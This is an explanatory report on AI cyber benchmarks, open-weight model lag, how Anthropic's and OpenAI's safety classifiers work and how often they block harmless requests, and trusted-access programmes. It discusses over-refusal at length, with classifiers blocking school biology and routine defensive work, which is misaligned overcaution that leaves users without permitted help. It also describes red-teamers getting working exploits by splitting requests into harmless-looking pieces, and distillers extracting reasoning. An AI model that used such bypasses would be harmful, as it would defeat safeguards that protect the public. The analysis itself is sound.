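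One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack. It scores points for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to arbitrary code execution, which means running any program the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

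The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
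| The Last Ones: complete attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | not given | up to 7 in 10 attempts |

Even a one-in-ten success rate is useful to an attacker, because attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run of this test costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two of Anthropic's models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can attack a weakly defended network from start to finish. However, the simulated network has no defenders or alarms, and its designers deliberately included an attack route. On a real network, the nine failed attempts might well expose the attacker.

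The comparison also leaves out the effect of safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI switched them off in the American closed models to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results show a large gap in ability, but they don't show what an ordinary customer can get. Kimi K3, though weaker, may be more useful to a security tester whose requests the closed models' safeguards block. The evidence on Kimi K3 is also thin, since its overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone.

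### How many months behind are open-weight models?

The gap between open-weight and closed models is often measured by how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. On general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the period from January to late May 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one.

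*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag in cyber ability looks somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put a later model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different set of tests. These estimates are all within the one-year upper limit that the *International AI Safety Report* gave in 2025.

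It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing, partly because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka found that earlier releases had lags of 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3), which show no clear trend.

The measured gap between models also depends on the choice of test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one set of benchmarks for models from every period, because each benchmark is a product of its time. For instance, once every good model gets nearly full marks on an old test, the gap between them seems to vanish.

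The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, if the best models start improving faster. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that open-weight models had not yet done so.

All of these measures count from when a closed model becomes available to the public or, at best, to an outside tester. Developers may have had the same ability in-house for some time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well AI finds and repairs software flaws, gives an idea of how much this matters because it counts from the first system of any kind to reach a given level. Public systems followed within seven to nine months, and open-weight models within 10 to 14 months for finding and confirming flaws. The survey treats these delays as upper limits. Open-weight models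 trailed public systems by only three to five months, in line with the other estimates, so most of the delay came before the public had access.

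## How do safety filters work, and how often do they block harmless requests?

On most subjects, customers never notice the safety filters on a hosted frontier model. But when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, including questions from school exams.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital depends on a program whose maker has gone out of business. The hospital's network administrator has the compiled program, which people can hardly read, but not the source code its programmers wrote. The administrator asks Fable 5 to look for security holes in the program.

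The model itself could decline this request, because Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later version Fable 5.1 gives results for this training without the separate classifiers. The test prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran them through the API with no added instructions, and again with the instructions that precede every conversation on its consumer website, Claude.ai.

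| | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, Claude.ai | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 96.94% | 99.54% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.01% | 0.59% | 0% | 0.34% |

For Fable 5.1, the website's instructions reduced harmful answers from about 5% to 0.5%, but also led the model to refuse about one harmless request in 300. The harmless requests tested were all on sensitive subjects, so refusals should be even rarer in ordinary conversations. Most of the blocking users notice therefore probably comes from the classifiers. The administrator's request mentions nothing criminal, and the model might well help with it if there were no classifiers.

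Fable 5.1 uses two classifiers in sequence for cybersecurity. The first is a probe, a small detector that analyzes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing text. The probe screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained only for this task, then determines whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. This presumably saves compute, because the probe uses numbers the main model already produces and the second model processes only part of the traffic.

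Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released after Fable 5, has the same two-stage check. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the check covers everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and connected tools. A document attached to a harmless question can therefore trip the filter. Opus 5 falls back to an older model less often than Fable 5 does. It never does so for questions about biology or chemistry, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields.

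Anthropic trained its cybersecurity classifiers on forbidden exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks that its own automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out over many steps, because those would allow abuse on a large scale.

A classifier of this kind usually produces a score, and its owner sets the threshold above which it blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The administrator's request would almost certainly score above the threshold. Anthropic's filters block searches for flaws in compiled programs because attackers, who seldom have the source code, use that technique more than defenders do.

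OpenAI also combines trained refusals with classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes training GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and adding automated monitors that look for suspicious activity. With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI made it possible for the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people who type the same words may get different answers.

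What happens after a block depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place, and the user got a notice each time. By August, Opus 5 had taken over the blocked biology questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explained that the same block produced a refusal through the API unless the developer had switched on an automatic retry with Opus 4.8. The administrator may still get useful help from Opus 4.8, but only within that model's ability. Because the classifiers fired consistently in every test of cyber skill, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

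Users who think the filter has made a mistake can click thumbs-down on the fallback or, for API requests, submit an appeal form, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. These safeguards limit help with building frontier AI models, and Anthropic at first applied them without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to block more harmless requests once these limits were visible, because visible filters are easier to work around. The developer Simon Willison noted that API users would also get a reason for each refusal under these limits.

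The last step comes after the conversation, when Anthropic can search its 30-day record of Fable 5's traffic for attacks and false positives. The company logs every time a person looks at the data. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers avoid the 30-day retention rule while it prepared a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Under that system, the customer does any human review by default.

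### Why the words of a request don't reveal its purpose

OpenAI gives "Find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that a filter can't judge from its text. A programmer who wants to repair the code could send it, but so could a thief who has copied the code and wants to break in. Knowledge or help that can serve both legitimate work and serious harm is called dual use. A classifier that reads only the conversation has to guess who is asking and with whose permission.

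In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. This is how it described them in July 2026:

| Category | Examples | Treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
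| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, response to an attack | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use even some of the techniques in the top row, such as evading detection software, to test their own systems. The second row describes the daily work of people whom companies pay to attack their networks before criminals do.

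Harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in biology, because a treatment may begin with a dangerous substance. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A chemist looking for a similar drug and a poisoner could ask the same first question about that venom. Makers of live vaccines also have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

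Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It blocked much more with Fable 5 because, it said, well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, the models had to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. They outperformed software built specially for work on proteins, and the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

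The third filtered area is distillation, where the content of a request may be harmless. An algebra question from a rival developer who wants to copy the model looks the same as one from a pupil. Distillation shows up in the pattern of requests, which are often spread over thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the model's earlier messages in a conversation while keeping the transcript of its reasoning. Distillers had used such edits to extract that reasoning.

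People who want to do harm can exploit the overlap between harmful and harmless requests. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known flaws. The filters blocked requests that stated the aim. In four sessions, the testers still got a working attack by asking for pieces that looked harmless on their own and leaving the critical steps to a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as much without Fable's help. A filter strict enough to block all those pieces would also block a lot of ordinary programming.

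### The safety margin

Requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with a wide ambiguous area between. Anthropic sets its classifier to block harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as some that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the classifier mislabels as harmless. It also limits the harm from many jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the boundary often reaches only requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported up to the end of June were of this minor kind.

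Anthropic says it widened the filter at launch because waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Blocking almost all biology requests let programmers and lawyers use the model in the meantime. If delay was the only alternative, biologists lost little, since they still had Opus 4.8 and would not have had Fable 5 either way. But they were worse off than everyone else, and they had only the company's word that a narrower filter wasn't ready.

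The margin also grew after launch. When the government acted on a report that outside researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considered the gap minor, saying the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that much weaker models could also do. But the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

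A company can reduce false positives by loosening the filter, which lets through more harmful requests as well as harmless ones, or by training a classifier that separates the two more accurately. For the August update to its biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, used them to generate new training data, and retrained the classifier. It checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy and how much from a looser filter.

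### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

Even a very accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Three numbers determine the result:

- p is the share of all requests that are harmful, called the base rate.
- r is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches.
- f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks.

The share of blocked requests that really are harmful is then:

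(r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

As an illustration, a filter might screen a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and catch 99% of the harmful ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. No company publishes all three rates for its own filters. This filter would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful. For half of the blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block no more than about one in every 10,000 harmless requests.

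In this example, the filter makes 9,999 mistakes, delaying or weakening the answers to 101 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. It is still worth using if one successful misuse would do more than 101 times the damage of one unnecessary fallback, which is plausible for a biological weapon but much less so for a minor software flaw. The filter is less useful if the attacker can get the same help from the fallback model or from a competitor.

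The base rate also explains why OpenAI's adjustable boundary makes sense. Suppose 1% of requests from users under suspicion are harmful. The same filter, applied to a million of their requests, would block 9,900 harmful ones and 9,900 harmless ones, so half of its blocks would be right. Programmes that vet users instead identify people who make so few harmful requests that a looser filter is enough.

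Small error rates also add up over a long conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks a share f of harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it blocks at least one of n harmless requests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, in a session of 50 requests, and about 39% in an automated job that sends 500.

Real mistakes cluster by subject rather than occurring independently. Suppose biologists account for 4% of all sessions, and the filter interrupts all of their sessions but only 1% of everyone else's. Overall, it would interrupt just under 5% of sessions. A company could truthfully report that more than 95% of sessions run without interruption, even though biologists would be unable to use the model for their work.

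### The rates that Anthropic has published

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model makes fewer unnecessary refusals than the previous model and handles harmful requests more safely, but it gives no rates. Anthropic's announcements give several figures for false positives, though each measures something different.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic reported | What is missing |
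|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 falls back in under 5% of sessions, on average | How many of the fallbacks were mistakes |
| 30 June | The new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless coding requests more often | Any rate |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | The rate before the change |
| September | 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives in Fable 5.1 | How much of the drop comes from new rules |

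The first figure is an upper limit on false positives because it includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. This limit applies only to the average. The figure also counts sessions, so a session with one fallback counts the same as a session with twenty.

The August update mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how a part of the body works. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so professional biologists may have noticed little change. In September, Anthropic repeated the 85% figure but described it more narrowly, as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

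Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives in its introduction, but later says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. An intervention is any block, right or wrong. Some of the drop comes from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 may now search source code for security flaws, though it still may not write programs that exploit them. Programmers see fewer blocks whatever the cause, but the figure doesn't show that the classifier became 60% more accurate.

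These figures can't be combined into a current overall rate, because Anthropic did not say how the original 5% was split among the three areas. An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks would have lowered the total from 5% of sessions to 0.75% if all the launch fallbacks had been in biology, but would have barely changed it if hardly any had been. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November, so even the newest row of the table covers an earlier version.

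None of the announcements gives the number of harmful requests that get past the filters in real use, but Anthropic does have test results. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every harmful example in the company's own cybersecurity test set. Gray Swan, another outside tester, used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. By Fable 5's launch, a public bug hunt had found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

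Such tests show how the filters handle attacks that somebody thought of. To count the harmful requests that the filters miss in ordinary traffic, people would have to read a large random sample of the requests the classifier let through. In the illustration, only one of those roughly 990,000 requests is harmful, so reviewers could read hundreds of thousands of them without finding it. This is a fair excuse for not having a precise figure. It also means the public can see roughly how much the filters inconvenience users but has much weaker evidence of how much harm they prevent.

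### What outsiders have measured

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and they were measuring it well before Fable 5. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In 2024 Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, a larger test with about 80,000 prompts, and found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

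Both sets mostly test whether a model reacts to alarming words, but Fable 5's biology filter blocked questions that contained none. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent experiment from the first days after launch, put 120 questions to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The questions came from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. One of the blocked questions described a population of giraffes in which an environmental change favours the tallest, and asked about natural selection.

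| Subject | Questions that Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered every one. Half of the subjects were in or near biology and chemistry, so the overall rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet the filter. The rates for each subject are more useful, even with so few questions. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, which confirms what Anthropic later said about blocking almost all biology. It blocked four fewer questions in virology, a difference the experiment's write-up emphasizes but that could easily be chance.

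Blocked requests in this experiment returned an error message and no answer from Opus 4.8. According to the write-up, when several AI agents work on one job, a single such error can halt them all. Someone with one question about giraffes can ask another model, but a company that runs an overnight analysis of medical papers might find in the morning that it stopped at the first abstract.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* described in June how organisations that rank models ran into the same filters on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it fell back in about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Test questions are harder and more scientific than most people's requests, so these rates are compatible with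 Anthropic's figure of 5%.

Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered its overall index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but this average hides how much the filter blocks in some fields. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

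The same two scores also support Anthropic's decision to pass blocked questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them. The 38-point difference on GPQA Diamond comes from questions that Fable 5 blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the weaker model's answer to a well-defined science question is often just as good. On the longer tasks in Agents' Last Exam, however, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 worked alone and 17.6% when the filter diverted work to Opus 4.8, although the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

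The independent evidence on security work is mixed. The filter let through all the exam questions on computer security but almost none of Vals AI's cybersecurity questions, perhaps because it reacted more to practical tasks than to facts about the subject. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Lee gave no count, and these were first impressions. But Anthropic's list classes incident response and log analysis as benign, so at least some of those fallbacks were mistakes by the company's own rules.

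Anthropic later measured this kind of mistake itself. It sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from its older Opus models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of those the newer filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but still more than Opus 5's. A defender who wants the fewest interruptions may therefore be better off with Opus 5, although it is less capable.

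## Who gets the less restricted versions?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI set up trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity that gave vetted users a model with fewer filters. Anthropic picked the organisations itself, while OpenAI invited applications and checked who the applicants were. By October, Anthropic was taking applications for its strongest models too.

### Hand-picked organisations and verified applicants

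Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, lists eleven partners that got Claude Mythos Preview, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got it. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, test compiled programs and stage practice break-ins. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Maintainers of open-source software could ask for access through a separate programme, but otherwise Anthropic chose who got access.

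In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company declined to name the new members, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted, so outsiders can't check how consistently it applied its criteria. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

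Choosing members by the damage an attack would do makes sense for widely used software, because one repair protects everyone who runs it. It doesn't help a hospital administrator with a program that no vendor maintains. Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 members were at most one in a thousand of those.

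OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies request access through their OpenAI representative, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. OpenAI wants to use "clear, objective criteria" and to automate the checks over time, so that its staff don't decide case by case who may defend themselves.

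Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Who gets access matters commercially as well as for security. Glasswing's partners include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products. Their smaller competitors did not have Mythos Preview in April. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure.

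In April, OpenAI reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less, for vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It did not yet offer the model to US government agencies.

### What OpenAI's levels unlock

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference with sample requests. One asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix works. The standard GPT-5.5 refused, but with trusted access the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on.

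The next request was to use the attack on a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered a defensive check instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for the highest level, built a tool and used it to break into a test server. OpenAI says this version is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more skilled.

That exchange doesn't show that the user had permission to attack the address. OpenAI had checked the user beforehand, and it relies on monitoring and account controls to catch abuse afterwards. This approach is reasonable because a request's wording doesn't reveal its purpose, but it gives people a reason to steal verified accounts. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to log in by phishing-resistant methods. GPT-5.5 with trusted access also still blocks some activities, such as stealing credentials, deploying malware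 and breaking into other people's systems.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend them to more defenders. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known Chrome flaws into attacks. Kimi K3 had scored 32%. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of the test material, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

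Ordinary customers get Astra with stricter filters, which OpenAI warned would cause more friction than it ultimately wants. A false alarm can stop a long task that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic compares its newest models with competitors including a "GPT-6 Cyber", so OpenAI seems to have kept a separate permissive model in the GPT-6 generation as well.

### Anthropic's three tiers

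Anthropic had also been running a Cyber Verification Program, which gave approved security staff fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet, its cheaper models. On 6 October it added the Mythos models, split the programme into three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the top one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
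|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
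| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews now take longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, so a freelance bug hunter and a company that tests power grids can use the same model, but with different filters. Access is much wider than it was under Glasswing in April, at least in principle.

Individuals need a paid subscription, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must also show evidence of their expertise and confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

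Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and interference in elections, and it warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work by mistake. It requires data retention so it can monitor for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

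How much a user gains from approval depends on their work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, scored 55.8%. Most programmers could tolerate that gap, but the stricter filters block the main work of people who write exploits for a living.

### Who has trouble qualifying

Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access. Someone who works alone testing clients' networks can't get permission to write exploits with Mythos, however skilled they are, unless they set up a firm that qualifies.

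A small firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit for discovering a flaw, a recognised testing accreditation or full membership of an international forum of security teams. Without any of these, it must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and produce a client reference, contract or test report from the last 12 months. An approved firm still needs separate permission to use the model for customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers give the model their own instructions.

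Students are in an even weaker position. Anthropic's list of suitable applicants for Defense Access covers security teams, open-source maintainers, bug hunters and individual researchers, and a student with no published work would have to qualify as one of these. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, concluded from early approvals that approval depends on public work linked to a specific organisation, such as write-ups, named vulnerabilities and conference talks. Such work is sensible evidence of good faith, but newcomers have the least of it, and access to the model could help them produce some.

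The same newsletter has one of the few first-hand accounts of how long approval takes. Claude's filters blocked a researcher's work in the morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher about three hours later. The newsletter describes both decisions as correct. This was a single case in spring, before the programme included Mythos, and the applicant had a public record.

Anthropic publishes targets for its decisions but not the number of applications, refusals or late reviews. OpenAI has announced how many users it intends to admit but not its refusal rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether small firms or foreign applicants are refused more often than others. The terms of the Cyber Verification Program include no appeal to an independent reviewer, but a rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

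A firm that doesn't qualify may still benefit from Mythos through products that use it. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to check, now runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes building the model into security tools that defenders already use. Such products are safer than open-ended access to the model, because users can't direct it freely, but they only help with tasks the vendor has planned for.

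### The route for biologists

Approval for security work does not relax the biology filters on Mythos. Anthropic relaxes those filters through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which leaves the other filters in place and has opened more slowly than the cyber programme.

Anthropic announced the plan with Fable 5 in June and expected some researchers to join within weeks. In late August it reported that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. In September the programme was still invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations, according to R&D World. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply, but gives no target date for decisions and no membership figure.

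Researchers without an invitation had a few partial alternatives. In a summer grant programme for rare diseases, Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". It also sells discounted subscriptions to academic laboratories, but these come with the ordinary biology filters. Only the principal investigator, who heads the laboratory, can sign up, and a doctoral student needs that person to add them.

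### The price in privacy

The 30-day record that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5, and it applies even when customers use either model through another company's cloud. Some business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of their requests and answers. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Even so, a bank or hospital that had promised its own clients confidentiality would have had to break that promise or go without the best model.

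Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers objected. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and monitors them there automatically. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law.

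The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Thirty-day retention is still the default for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the new system was not yet generally available in early December. Eligible customers who are waiting for it can use the models with no stored record, but a freelance researcher on an individual plan does not have that option. This suggests that Anthropic finds the record useful but can do without it for customers it knows well.

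OpenAI faces the same trade-off. It warned in April that its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention, particularly for customers on third-party platforms, where it knows less about who is using the model and why.

### Prices and usage caps

The table shows Anthropic's prices per million tokens for its Mythos-class models and the cost of a job with 5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens, with no discount for repeated input.

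| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 | $125 | $187.50 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | $10 | $50 | $75 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $60 |

The price fell by 68% in seven months. Long jobs became even cheaper in September, when Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored input by 75%. Anthropic estimated that this lowered the total bill by about 25% for typical work and by up to 45% for agents that work in many steps. But the top models were still expensive compared with the others. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models at its launch, according to Axios, so the same job would have cost $37.50 on Opus.

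Mythos and Fable cost the same, so customers aren't paying extra for weaker filters. Anthropic said it planned to move Fable 5 from subscriptions to usage credits because demand would be high and hard to predict. The model was offline on 23 June, the planned date for the move.

The current terms are a compromise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available on all paid plans. Subscribers to Pro, the cheapest plan for individuals, must buy credits to use Fable or Mythos. Subscribers to the larger Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on the two models combined, then must buy credits or switch to another model.

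Customers can pay to exceed the weekly cap, but not to bypass a safety filter. The cap also applies equally to a request for a poem and a request for malware, and it hardly hinders a criminal who expects to earn more from an attack than the tokens cost.

### Exclusion by country or owner

Anthropic excludes some customers because of who owns them, however much they can pay and however good their record is. Under its September 2025 policy, a London company with a Chinese majority owner can't buy even the filtered models.

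For the security programme, Anthropic also uses criteria that depend more on judgement. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to others or compel the applicant to give access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These risks are real, but an applicant can't check in advance whether its country passes, and OpenAI says it wants to avoid this sort of discretion.

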